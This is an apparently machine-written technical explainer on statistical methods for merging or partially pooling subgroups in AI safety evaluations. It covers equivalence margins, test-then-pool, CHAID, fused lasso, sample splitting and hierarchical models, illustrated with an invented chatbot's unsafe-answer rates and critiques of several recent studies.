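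These numbers are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. He uses 0.842, the value for a test that can fail in only one tail, but he assumes a true difference of zero, where the test can fail in either tail. His formula therefore gives about 60% power. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises every requirement by 39%, which brings the one for MMLU to about 3,000 questions. Certifying equivalence then takes more items than detecting a difference at the same margin, the opposite of what Singh says. He found that ten of the 11 claims with enough information to assess used enough items for a 2-point margin, but that count may be somewhat too high.

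His survey of existing results doesn't depend on the formula. He compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases, each a pair of models on one task. Among older models compressed by volunteers, 4.9% of cases passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% did neither. Among newer models from a single vendor, the figures were 17%, 6% and 78%. Better compression had made differences harder to find, but most of the tests were still too small to rule out differences larger than 2 points.

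Evaluators comparing two versions of a chatbot on the same prompts can use Singh's paired method. It doesn't help them decide whether to merge two harm categories, because a prompt in category 1 has no counterpart in category 7. Showing that two categories' rates are within 2 points of each other would take about 2,790 prompts in each category when the rates are near 7%.

### Where the margin comes from

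The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and critics can fairly ask who chose it. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares variants of a language-model design, two at a time, by their average prediction error. Five of the ten pairs are equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten are equivalent at 0.03.

The best margins are based on the consequences of a difference. Lower back pain researchers often use 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, that is the point at which patients report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal". A field can also agree on a standard. For example, drug regulators accept a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of its average level in the body to the original drug's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

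AI evaluations have mostly chosen their margins on weaker grounds. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human graders typically disagree by more than that. This is a reasonable floor, since smaller differences are hard to interpret. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to show that eight models perform alike, because another group of models is 30 to 48 points away. But a difference of a few points may still matter even when other differences are much larger. Both papers also report results at other margins, so readers can apply their own.

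Some researchers find no good basis for choosing the largest difference to treat as negligible. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 43 countries, acknowledges this and uses a conventional "small" effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. That choice would be hard to defend in a safety test. At a 7% unsafe rate, a tenth of a standard deviation is about 2.6 percentage points, a threshold that isn't based on the harm involved.

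Tomek and colleagues respond to the objection that the margin is arbitrary by saying that the choice always depends on context and that an equivalence test at least opens it to criticism. A better answer is that an evaluator who merges after a non-significant difference test is also using a margin, but one determined by the sample size. With 50 prompts per category at rates near 7%, a difference test has 80% power only for gaps of about 14 percentage points or more. Few developers would specify 14 points as a difference too small to matter. The developer should instead base the margin on the harm at stake and the 12% limit.

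Computing the margin from the results makes the test meaningless, since any data will pass if the margin is wide enough. The smallest margin at which the data pass is still worth reporting, but under another name. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, calls such figures "exclusion bounds". One of its bounds, from 33 observations, is 0.43 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive rather than as evidence of no effect.

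### Test-then-pool

Clinical researchers often want to add patients from past studies to a small control group. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* describes a method for deciding whether to do this, called test-then-pool. Researchers first test whether the current and borrowed patients have the same outcomes. If the test finds a significant difference, they discard the borrowed patients. Otherwise, they merge the two groups and run the main analysis as usual. If they have less prior trust that the groups are similar, they can raise the significance level of the preliminary test, which makes merging harder.

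In *Considerations for pooling real-world data as a comparator cohort*, Backenroth, Royce and colleagues (2023) simulated testing whether two groups differ before merging them. Every patient in a trial gets a new cancer drug, and the researchers compare them with 25 patients from each of two outside databases. The drug has no effect. Half the patients respond in both the trial and the first database, but faulty records lower the recorded response rate in the second. The researchers merge the databases unless a test for a difference between them gives a p-value below 0.10. The final comparison should produce a false positive at most 5% of the time.

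| True rate in second database | Trials that merge | False positives among those | False positives if all merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| 40% | 87% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 67% | 14% | 13% |
| 20% | 36% | 30% | 27% |

In the last row, the databases differ by 30 points, and the test detects this in only 64% of trials. The other 36% merge, and 30% of those falsely show a benefit, so merged trials produce false positives in nearly 11% of all trials. Any false positives from unmerged trials would add to that figure.

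Merging can also hide a real benefit. When the drug raised the response rate from 50% to 80% and the second database's rate was 20 points too high, 67% of trials merged. Their average estimate of the benefit was about 20 points instead of 30, and only half of them detected it.

The last two columns of the table are more troubling than the 11%. One would expect the trials that passed the test to be safer to merge than trials in general, but their error rate is the same or slightly higher. The test reduces the number of bad mergers without making the remaining ones any better. Backenroth and colleagues explain that the average of the two databases hardly depends on how similar their observed rates are. The algebra shows why. The test depends on the difference between the two observed rates and the merged estimate on their sum, and

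Cov(p̂₁ + p̂₂, p̂₁ − p̂₂) = Var(p̂₁) − Var(p̂₂).

With equal variances this is zero, so passing the test carries almost no information about the error in the merged rate.

For rare failures the variances are not equal, and this makes merged results look safer than they should. A category with a true unsafe rate of 14% varies more from test to test than one with a rate of 4%, so when their measured rates are similar, it is usually because the riskier category's measured rate fell below its true rate. If these are the true rates for categories 7 and 1 and the developer uses Fisher's test at the 5% level, the two categories pass the test for merging about 74% of the time. In those cases the merged rate averages about 8.5%, below the 9% midpoint of the two true rates, while category 7's true rate is above the release limit.

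Backenroth and colleagues recommend choosing what to merge on substantive grounds and using the test only to describe the data.

### Replacing the preliminary test

One fix is to use an equivalence test as the preliminary test. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2020, according to *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (Yang, Liu and Evans, 2026). The test limits the chance of merging groups that differ by more than a chosen margin. But groups that pass may still differ by a smaller amount, and the final analysis treats them as identical.

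Suppose the developer has tested the old chatbot on 446 prompts in category A and 446 in category B, where the true rates differ by 3 points. With a 5-point margin, the two categories would pass the equivalence test about a third of the time. The developer then merges them and compares the merged rate with the new chatbot's rate on 446 prompts in category A. Even if the new chatbot is no different from the old one, the merged rate is off from category A's true rate by 1.5 points, so the developer would find a significant change about 17% of the time instead of 5%. A larger final test would make these false positives more common, because the 1.5-point error would remain while the standard error shrank.

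Yang and colleagues correct the final test, a step that they say Li and colleagues did not work out. In the developer's case, their method, called a partial bootstrap, simulates a world in which the new version is the same as the old in category A, while category B keeps whatever difference it has. The computer draws two random samples from the old version's category A results and uses one as a stand-in for the new version. It then draws a sample from category B, merges it with the old version's sample from A, and measures how much further the stand-in is from the merged group than the old version is. Repeating this many times shows how large that difference in distance can get by chance. Since the gap between A and B is present in every repetition, it no longer makes the chatbot look changed. An alternative, the partial permutation, shuffles results between the old and new versions in category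 A and leaves category B alone.

In simulations with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the partial bootstrap test had actual rates of 6.4% to 7.4%, and the partial permutation test had rates of 5.1% to 6.5%. A rate of 7.4% is higher than chance would explain in 1,000 runs. The bootstrap test is guaranteed to hold the nominal rate only in large samples, so the permutation test is probably the better choice for small subgroups, though it usually has somewhat less power.

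Yang and colleagues applied the method to a Mexican programme that gave poor families cash if their children attended school. They used 200 villages in the programme, 50 outside it, and data on those 50 from the year before. With borrowing, they detected the programme's effect in 61% of repetitions, against 40% without. The comparison is imperfect because the method assumes independent samples and the borrowed data came from the same 50 villages. If category B differs from A in the same direction as the new chatbot does, merging hides part of the change, and with a large margin the power can fall below that of not merging at all. Yang and colleagues therefore advise a small margin.

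Their method also compares whole distributions of scores rather than averages. This helps with graded scores, but not with safe-or-unsafe marks, because the rate of unsafe marks fully describes their distribution.

Another option is to plan ahead for a failed equivalence test. Wied, Posch and Hilgers (2024), in *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data*, describe a trial that recruits some of its patients, tests whether they are equivalent to past patients, and merges the two groups if they pass. If they fail, the trial recruits more patients and ignores the old ones. With suitably strict significance levels, the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. The trial has to recruit at least half of its full sample before the test, or about 71% if there are as many past patients as the full control group would have. The full sample is also larger than an ordinary trial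 would need. An evaluator could similarly write more prompts for a category that fails the test, which usually costs far less than recruiting patients.

### Intervals after a merge

When two categories are merged because they passed a test, a 95% confidence interval that treats the merger as planned in advance can miss either category's true rate much more than 5% of the time. Categories 1 and 7 together had 9 unsafe answers in 100, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 4.8% to 16.2%. If their true rates are 4% and 14%, intervals computed this way after a pass on Fisher's test contain category 1's true rate only about 36% of the time and category 7's only about 64%.

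The interval is too narrow because it treats the gap between the categories as zero, when the test has merely failed to show otherwise. Category 7's observed rate can be written as

p̂₇ = (p̂₁ + p̂₇)/2 + (p̂₇ − p̂₁)/2.

The merged estimate includes only the first term, and its interval omits the uncertainty in the second. If the developer adds all of that uncertainty back, they get the ordinary interval for category 7 alone, so merging adds no precision.

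An equivalence test limits the second term. If the gap is at most 5 points, the merged rate of two equally large categories is at most 2.5 points from either true rate, and the developer can widen the interval by that much on each side. With 446 prompts in each category, the widened interval is about ±4.2 points, compared with ±2.4 from Category 7's own 446 prompts.

No such adjustment works if the developer also used the results to choose which categories to test. In *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls*, Chiam, König and Posch (2026) give the example of three past trials in which 15%, 20% and 25% of control patients responded. Dropping the third makes the remaining two look more consistent, but it also lowers the average from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new drug look better. They point out that such selection causes bias even when past and current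 patients are truly comparable, and that a later test of compatibility can't remove the bias.

Categories 1 to 6 in the developer's data are a similar case, because they are the six with the lowest rates out of eight. Their homogeneity test gives a chi-square of 1.6 on five degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.90, but this is weaker support for merging them at 3.7% than it appears. Even if all eight categories had a true rate of 7%, the six lowest observed rates would typically average between 5% and 6%, and they would look more alike than the rates of six categories chosen in advance.

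## Merging many neighbouring categories into bins

The developer's eight harm categories form 28 pairs, and the results of testing every pair often don't define a consistent set of larger groups, or bins. The developer needs a rule for which categories are allowed to merge and a procedure for deciding which of those to merge.

### Which categories are neighbours

Some categories have a natural order. For example, evaluators often sort tasks by difficulty or by how long they take a person. They should then merge only adjacent bands, because a bin that held the easiest and hardest tasks but not those in between would be hard to interpret. Other categories belong to a taxonomy, and evaluators should merge these only under a shared heading. Two kinds of fraud could merge into "financial crime", but neither could merge with a kind of harassment. If the categories have neither an order nor a taxonomy,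 evaluators can measure how similar they are, such as by comparing the wording of their prompts, and merge those within a chosen distance.

These structures differ greatly in how many groupings they allow. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight unordered categories into bins, including the extremes of eight separate bins and a single bin. If the categories have an order and only adjacent ones can merge, there are 128. If they form a tree, with four pairs under two broader headings, there are 26. An evaluator who can choose among 4,140 groupings will find one that suits the data, even if it reflects nothing real. Even an imperfect structure is therefore useful if the evaluator fixes it before seeing the results.

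### Why pairwise tests don't settle the bins

Categories 1, 7 and 8 had 2, 7 and 10 unsafe answers out of 50 each. The difference between 1 and 8 is significant under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.03), but the differences between 1 and 7 (p = 0.16) and between 7 and 8 (p = 0.60) are not. Statistical indistinguishability is not transitive, so two categories can each be indistinguishable from a third and still differ significantly from each other. Roughly, two rates are indistinguishable if the gap between them is less than two standard errors, and two such gaps in the same direction can add up to nearly four.

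The bins therefore depend on which categories the developer merges first. Merging categories 1 and 7 first gives 9 unsafe answers in 100, which does not differ significantly from category 8 (p = 0.07), so all three end up in one bin with an unsafe answer rate of 12.7%. Merging 7 and 8 first gives 17 in 100, which differs significantly from category 1 (p = 0.03), so category 1 stays separate at 4%.

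A stricter rule would put categories in the same bin only if no two of them differ significantly. This prevents the three-way merger but still allows more than one set of bins. Category 7 does not differ significantly from any other category (the smallest p-value is 0.06, against categories 2 and 6), so it can be binned with either categories 1 to 6 or category 8. Its reported rate is 5.1% in the first case and 17% in the second. The developer's release limit is 12%, so this choice could decide whether category 7 appears to pass.

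The problem gets worse with long chains. Suppose ten difficulty bands have true unsafe rates that rise in steps of 3 points, from 3% to 30%. With 50 prompts in each band, a test would almost never distinguish one band from the next, yet the first and last bands are 27 points apart. Equivalence tests have a milder version of this problem. If A and B are within 5 points of each other, and so are B and C, then A and C could be up to 10 points apart.

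### Merging the least different pair

The best-known procedure for merging unordered categories is part of CHAID (chi-square automatic interaction detection), a method for building decision trees that Kass (1980) designed for categorical outcomes in *An Exploratory Technique for Investigating Large Quantities of Categorical Data*. It starts with a table of outcomes by category, here the safe and unsafe answers in each harm category. According to *Class CHAID*, the documentation for IMSL's implementation, CHAID runs a chi-square test on every pair of categories and merges the least significantly different pair if the difference is not significant at a set threshold. It then treats the merged pair as a single category and repeats the process until all the remaining bins differ significantly from one another.

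According to IBM's *CHAID node*, the same procedure can merge any two categories if they are unordered, but only adjacent ones if they are ordered.

For the invented data, let the stopping rule be that merging ends once every remaining pair differs at the 5% level. Treating the eight categories as unordered, CHAID proceeds as follows:

| Step | What merges | Observed rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
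| 1 to 3 | 1, 4 and 5 into one bin; 2 and 6 into another | identical within each bin | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 4 and 5 with 3 | 4% and 6% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 7 with 8 | 14% and 20% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 4 and 5 with 2 and 6 | 4.5% and 2% | 0.28 |
| Stop | 1 to 6 stay apart from 7 and 8 | 3.7% and 17% | 0.000006 |

CHAID ends with two bins, one with 11 unsafe answers in 300 and the other with 17 in 100. Any threshold between 0.00001 and 0.27 would have produced the same two bins, so the choice of 5% hardly matters here. A threshold of 0.5 would have stopped CHAID after step 4 and left categories 7 and 8 separate.

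CHAID always merges the closest pair, so it avoids arbitrary starting points, but like test-then-pool it merges more readily when there are fewer prompts. IBM's *CHAID Subcommand (TREE command)* warns that small values of the merging threshold tend to produce more merging, so a developer who lowered it from 0.05 to 0.01 to be stricter would make it easier for unlike categories to merge.

CHAID partly corrects for having searched for the bins. There are 127 ways to divide eight unordered categories into two bins, so CHAID multiplies the final p-value by 127, which raises it to about 0.0008. This is still strong evidence that the two bins differ. But the correction changes only the p-value, not the estimated rates of 3.7% and 17%.

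The upper bin is of limited help with the release decision because its 95% Wilson interval, 10.9% to 25.5%, still includes the limit. The interval is narrower than the one for category 8 alone, but its lower end is also slightly lower because including category 7 reduced the rate.

### Using a known order

If the developer knows that harder requests draw more unsafe answers, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm can use that order to choose the bins. It takes the rate of unsafe answers and the number of prompts in each difficulty band. It goes through the bands from easiest to hardest, and whenever a band has a lower rate than the one before, it merges the two and gives them their combined rate. If that rate is lower than the preceding bin's, it merges again. The resulting rates never fall as difficulty rises, and they fit the observed rates as closely as possible under that constraint, measured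 by the sum of squared differences weighted by the number of prompts in each band.

Suppose the eight categories were difficulty bands, with category 1 the easiest. Their rates are 4%, 2%, 6%, 4%, 4%, 2%, 14% and 20%. Band 2 has a lower rate than band 1, so they merge at 3%. Band 4 has a lower rate than band 3, so they merge at 5%. Bands 5 and 6 have lower rates than this merged bin, so they join it and bring its rate down to 4%. Bands 7 and 8 are already in order and stay separate. This leaves four bins, with rates of 3%, 4%, 14% and 20%.

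The algorithm doesn't use a significance test, so it keeps bands at 3% and 4% separate even though the data can't distinguish them. It would also keep bands at 14% and 20% separate even if each had only five prompts. It tends to put the lowest estimate too low and the highest too high, because there are no bands beyond them to correct the error.

A wrong assumption about the order does more damage. A chatbot might reliably refuse the most extreme requests, because they are so obvious, and fail most often on those of moderate severity. If three equally large bands, in order of increasing severity, had failure rates of 4%, 20% and 2%, pool-adjacent-violators would treat the drop as noise and merge the last two bands at 11%. The middle band would then appear to meet the 12% limit.

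The fused lasso also merges adjacent bands, but it doesn't assume that the rates rise. Let y_i be the observed rate in band i and β_i its estimate. For bands of equal size, the fused lasso chooses the estimates that minimise

½ Σ (y_i − β_i)² + λ Σ |β_{i+1} − β_i|.

The first sum penalises estimates that are far from the data, and the second penalises differences between neighbours. Because the second sum uses absolute values rather than squares, it makes many differences exactly zero, and neighbouring bands with equal estimates form a bin. A larger λ produces fewer bins. The full fused lasso also has a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero, which would be a poor idea for unsafe rates. If the categories belong to a taxonomy or are linked by a similarity measure, the second sum can run over every pair of neighbours instead of consecutive bands.

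With the same eight bands, and rates measured in percentage points, the estimates are:

| λ | Bands 1 to 6 | Band 7 | Band 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% to 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 14% | 17% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 14% | 14% |
| 12 | 5.7% | 11% | 11% |
| 20 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

At λ = 6 the fused lasso produces the same two bins as CHAID, but their estimated rates are 9.3 percentage points apart instead of 13.3, because the penalty removes small gaps and also shrinks the larger ones. At λ = 12 the bins are the same, but the upper bin's estimated rate falls below the release limit. A developer who uses the fused lasso to choose bins should therefore calculate each bin's rate from the raw counts, which restores the upper bin's rate to 17%.

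Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model to part of the data with several values of λ and keep the value that best predicts the rest. This is reasonable for prediction, but it gives an error in the most dangerous band no more weight than an equal error in the safest band.

### Choosing and testing bins on the same data

All of these procedures use the results to draw the bins, so the bins look more different from one another than they are. Suppose all eight categories had a true rate of 7%. The two with the highest observed rates would still exceed the other six by about 5.5 points on average. If the developer put those two in a bin and compared it with the rest as though the bins had been planned in advance, an ordinary test at the 5% level would find a significant difference about 40% of the time.

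Within a bin, the error goes the other way, and differences between categories look smaller than they are. Suppose the true rates in categories 7 and 8 were 10% and 24%, one within the limit and one far above it. With 50 prompts in each, a chi-square test would miss the difference slightly more than half the time, and the categories would merge. In those cases, the observed gap would average roughly 9 points instead of 14. A homogeneity test inside a finished bin is therefore almost certain to find no significant difference, as happened with categories 1 to 6.

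The remedy is to choose the bins and estimate their rates on separate data. The developer could use 25 prompts from each category to choose the bins, then estimate the rates from the other 25. Rewordings of one scenario have to stay in the same half, since otherwise the second half would partly repeat the first. With this split, the chance variation that influenced the choice of bins doesn't carry over into the estimates, so ordinary confidence intervals and tests are valid for those bins.

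Using half the prompts to choose the bins and the other half to test them reduces statistical power. If the true failure rates were 3.7% in categories 1 to 6 and 17% in categories 7 and 8, a test on all 400 prompts with bins fixed in advance would detect the gap about 93% of the time. A test on 200 prompts would detect it about 67% of the time, and the first half might also have produced the wrong bins. Another option is to choose the bins from an earlier version's results and use every new prompt for estimation. This works well if the two versions fail in similar categories. If they don't, the estimates are still valid for the bins, but the bins may combine categories whose failure rates now differ.

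Sample splitting in general has this limitation. Fresh data give an unbiased rate for the bin as a whole, but not for each category in it. If a bin combines two equally sized categories with true rates of 10% and 24%, the fresh data will show a rate of about 17%, which is too high for the first category and too low for the second.

### Bins in recent studies

An evaluator can avoid much of this selection problem by merging categories by meaning instead of by results. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents find the bugs that software maintainers go on to fix, using 2,457 such bugs from 20 code repositories. To compare the kinds of bug that agents and maintainers found, Claude Opus 5 proposed 38 bug types from a sample, and Claude Sonnet 5 assigned each of 5,416 bugs to one of them. Opus then merged types with fewer than 50 bugs into their closest neighbours,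 which left 33 types. It could keep a small type only if the type was "conceptually irreducible", and it had to give a reason.

Opus received the name, definition, size and some example titles of each type, but not how the bugs divided between agents and maintainers. The merging was therefore unlikely to exaggerate or hide the difference the study was measuring. Paina and colleagues also drew up the types from both groups' bugs, so that the list wouldn't fit one group's bugs better than the other's.

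The researchers validated other parts of the study more thoroughly than the bins. Their automated method for deciding whether two reports describe the same bug had 99% precision and 98% recall on a set with 67 expert-confirmed matches. The AI judges that decided whether a reported bug was real agreed with a human on 93% of the 131 findings where both reached a verdict. A language model judged the merged bug types to be close in meaning, but the researchers' account of how they built the types includes no test of whether the merged types were similar in how often agents or maintainers found them.

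The floor of 50 also applied to both sides' bugs combined, so it didn't guarantee enough bugs from each side. One type that met the floor, rules applied in the wrong order, includes only four bugs that maintainers fixed. This type's share of the agents' findings was about eight times its share of the maintainers' fixes, but with so few fixes, a 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 3 to 29. For one later analysis, Paina and colleagues used only the 28 types with at least ten bugs from each side, which is a better safeguard for a comparison.

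Evaluators can also borrow bins from earlier research. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) studied seven language models on 15 multilingual benchmarks covering 63 languages. It grouped the languages into five tiers that Joshi and colleagues had defined in 2020 by how much text, labelled data and software each language has. The tiers predate the models' results, so nobody could have fitted them to those results. Average scores rose from 0.42 in the lowest tier to 0.70 in the highest, and all ten comparisons between tiers were significant with the models combined.

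Those p-values probably overstate the evidence. Uppadhyay and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, a rank-based homogeneity test whose statistic can't exceed the number of observations minus one. They report a value of 1,244 for the language-understanding benchmarks, so they must have counted each of the 63 languages many times, once for each model and task, and treated those scores as independent.

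More importantly for merging, tests between tiers don't show whether languages within a tier perform similarly. Two tiers can differ significantly on average even if each contains both strong and weak languages. The tiers also separate better for some models than for others. For the largest Qwen model tested, the third and fourth tiers did not differ significantly on language understanding (p = 0.09), but that alone doesn't justify merging them.

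Uppadhyay and colleagues considered dividing languages into those that use the Latin alphabet and those that don't, but rejected this because the second group would combine Devanagari, Arabic and Chinese characters and hide differences they had observed between scripts. Keeping the scripts separate caused a problem on text-generation tasks, which covered only 12 languages. Nine of the ten scripts had just one language each, so the model couldn't separate the effect of a script from the effect of its only language. They left those tasks out of the main analysis.

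The most ambitious approach learns the groups from measured similarity. Kojima, Hanada and Sato (2026), in *A Trajectory-Informed Clustering Approach for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, did this for trials that give one drug to patients with several types of cancer. Each type is a basket, often with only 20 to 50 patients. The usual measure is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink enough to count as a response. Kojima and colleagues also use how each patient's disease status changes between check-ups, such as from stable disease to partial response. They summarise each basket in five numbers: the observed response rate and the estimated shares of patients who end in each of four states. The distance between two baskets is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers.

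Baskets that are close together form a cluster. The number of clusters is chosen using the silhouette score, which compares each basket's average distance to the others in its cluster with its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Baskets in the same cluster then share information through a hierarchical model, without merging completely.

Kojima and colleagues tested this in simulated trials with five baskets. When three baskets were of one kind and two of another, with 20 patients each, the method found the correct grouping in 93% of trials, compared with 22% for clustering on the response rate alone. The chance of detecting a real benefit in one of the two better baskets was 57%, compared with 40% when they analysed each basket separately. With three kinds of basket, the method found the correct grouping only about half the time. These results depend on simulated patients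 whose paths follow the kind of process the method assumes. Kojima and colleagues applied for real trial data but were not given access.

The method did badly when all five baskets were the same. It put them in a single cluster in fewer than 0.1% of trials and usually split them into two. The silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so the method starts from two and falls back to one only if the best score is very low, which almost never happened. With 20 patients per basket, the false-positive rate was about 7%, above the intended 5%. It was 3.5% when all the baskets shared information and 3.1% when none did. The same patients determined both the clusters and the estimates, so baskets that had done well by chance were clustered together and reinforced one another's results. With 50 patients per basket, the false-positive rate fell to just under 6%, but the method still split identical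 baskets almost every time.

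## Partial pooling: letting subgroups share information

A hierarchical model lets subgroups share information without anyone first deciding which of them are alike. It treats the subgroups' true rates as draws from a common distribution. The evaluator estimates that distribution from all the results and uses it to adjust each subgroup's observed rate.

### The model and its weights

The simplest version has two layers:

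θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²).

Here θ_j is the true unsafe rate in category j, and y_j is the observed rate. In the first layer, the true rates scatter around an average μ with a between-group variance of τ². In the second, an observed rate scatters around the true one with a sampling variance of s_j², the square of its standard error. Herlihy and colleagues derive the resulting estimate:

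estimate_j = μ + w_j (y_j − μ), where w_j = τ² / (τ² + s_j²).

Each category keeps a share w_j of its distance from the average. Statisticians call the movement toward the average shrinkage. The formula combines evidence from a category's own test result, which has variance s_j², and from its membership of a family of categories centred on μ with variance τ². The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives w_j. When τ is zero, the categories are identical, so the weight is zero and they are pooled completely. The weight approaches 1 as τ grows, and each category then keeps its own rate.

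In Bayesian terms, the first layer is a prior distribution, which describes a category before its own results are known. The distribution adjusted for those results is the posterior. Its mean is the estimate above, and its variance is w_j s_j², which is always smaller than the sampling variance.

The model assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand indicates which will have higher rates. If the developer had never trained the chatbot to refuse requests in category 8, this assumption would be false, and there would be little reason to pull the estimate for category 8 toward the others.

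### Shrinking the eight categories

The developer first has to estimate τ. The eight observed rates have a variance of 42.3 squared percentage points. Sampling noise accounts for 13.0 of this at a 7% rate and 50 prompts. The remaining 29.3 is the estimated between-group variance, so τ is about 5.4 points. (If the remainder is negative, the usual estimate is zero.) The weight is 29.3/42.3, or 0.69.

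Partial pooling keeps 69% of category 8's 13-point gap above the average, which gives an estimate of 16%. Category 7's estimate drops from 14% to 11.8%, just under the 12% release limit.

Suppose the developer instead assumes that τ is 2 points, perhaps because an earlier chatbot's categories varied by about that much. The weight becomes 4/(4 + 13), or 0.24, and the estimate for category 8 falls to 10%.

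| Category | Observed | Estimate, τ = 5.4 | Chance above 12% | Estimate, τ = 2 | Chance above 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | 2% | 3.5% | under 1% | 5.8% | under 1% |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4% | 4.9% | 1% | 6.3% | under 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 6.3% | 3% | 6.8% | under 1% |
| 7 | 14% | 11.8% | 48% | 8.6% | 3% |
| 8 | 20% | 16.0% | 91% | 10.1% | 13% |

A developer who compares the estimates with the limit would hold back the chatbot in the first case and release it in the second, even though both cases have the same 28 unsafe answers and differ only in the prior. The results are evidence against the 2-point assumption, because eight observed rates would vary this much in only about 1.5% of tests if τ were 2. But a developer who fixes τ in advance and never checks it would miss this evidence.

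### The probability of exceeding the limit

A point estimate is a poor guide near a limit. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue for decision rules based on probabilities. If a capability threshold is set at 25% correct answers, for example, they say it makes little sense to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. In the table, category 7 passes based on its estimate of 11.8%, although there is a 48% chance that its true rate is above the limit.

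The developer could decide beforehand that no category may have more than a 5% chance of exceeding 12%. With τ at 5.4 points, categories 7 and 8 would both fail. With τ at 2 points, category 7 would pass, but category 8 would fail because it has a 13% chance of exceeding 12%. These probabilities also depend on the prior, so the rule doesn't remove the problem, but in this case it prevents the worst mistake.

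The difference is larger when the data are weaker. If category 8's 50 prompts were rewordings of a few scenarios and gave only as much information as about nine independent prompts, its sampling variance would rise to about 72. With τ still at 5.4 points, its estimate would fall to 10.8%, which is under the limit, so the worse test would make the category look safer to anyone who judged it by the estimate alone. The chance that its true rate is over the limit would still be 39%.

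The developer has to choose how to calculate the sampling variance. The calculation above uses the variance at the overall rate of 7% for every category, which is similar to what Herlihy and colleagues do. If the developer instead uses each category's own rate, category 8's sampling variance is 32 rather than 13, and its estimate falls to about 13%. A category with no unsafe answers would get a sampling variance of zero, so the model wouldn't shrink its estimate at all.

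Modeling the counts directly is better. In a beta-binomial model, the true rates follow a beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and the number of unsafe answers follows a binomial distribution. With about the same average and spread, this model estimates rates of 16.2% for category 8 and 11.9% for category 7, almost the same as the normal model's estimates. But the chance that category 8 is over the limit drops from 91% to 83%, because the normal model understates the noise in high rates.

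### When there are only a few groups

The usual objection to partial pooling is that a few groups provide little information about how much groups vary. With eight categories, adding prompts to each one helps only up to a point, because there are still just eight draws from the shared distribution.

For the developer's data, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 2.3 to 12.7 points. Category 8's estimate would be 10.8% at the lower end and 19% at the upper end. The 16% estimate is less certain than it looks, because the formula treats the estimated τ of 5.4 points as if it were known.

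A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on τ and averages over its plausible values. If all values of τ are equally likely beforehand, the chances of exceeding the limit are about 87% for category 8 and 49% for category 7, close to the figures in the table. With eight groups, averaging over τ makes little difference as long as its prior is wide.

The prior on τ matters more when there are fewer groups. With eight groups, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the observed rates runs from 0.66 to 2.0 times its measured value. With five, the number of tasks pooled in a biology trial, the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times. With two, it runs from 0.45 to 32 times, so the data provide almost no information about τ.

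### HiBayES

HiBayES is a set of hierarchical models and a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluation results are often nested, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains such as coding or reasoning. HiBayES allows partial pooling at each of these levels. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so estimated rates stay between 0 and 1.

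In the first demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The posterior means were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all items would give about 78%, because most were reasoning items. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was about 65%, midway between the two domains.

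They describe their priors as "mildly informative". The prior for the standard deviation between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which gives values above 0.2 less than a 5% chance. Near a 7% rate, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 0.65 percentage points. The two domains were much further apart than this prior makes likely, but each had more than a thousand items, so the prior hardly affected the estimates.

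With 50 prompts per category, this model would pull category 8 in the invented data from 20% down to roughly 8% if applied without changes. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting a model, and a developer who did this would see that the prior makes a category like 8 almost impossible. The priors suit their example, but they would be dangerous defaults for a safety test with small subgroups.

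Their rule for equivalence has a similar weakness. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower posterior interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is easy to satisfy when a small test produces a wide interval. For example, one unsafe answer in five prompts gives a Wilson interval of about 4% to 62%. That interval contains those for both category 7 and category 8, so the rule would treat a category with this result as equivalent to either.

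The third demonstration is more useful for tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. It used 11,650 results from four models on GAIA, a set of 165 such tasks, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, whereas an ordinary binomial model predicts more tasks with intermediate success rates. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own rate, fitted the results better by a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

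All three demonstrate the method on real results, where the true rates are unknown, so they can't show whether partial pooling brought the estimates closer to the truth.

### NIST's mixed models

A mixed model treats some quantities as fixed unknowns and others as draws from a common distribution. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 work on evaluation statistics, describes applying mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The question difficulties are treated as draws, so the mixed model shares information between questions. Since all 22 language models answer the same questions, each one's results help to estimate how hard a question is.

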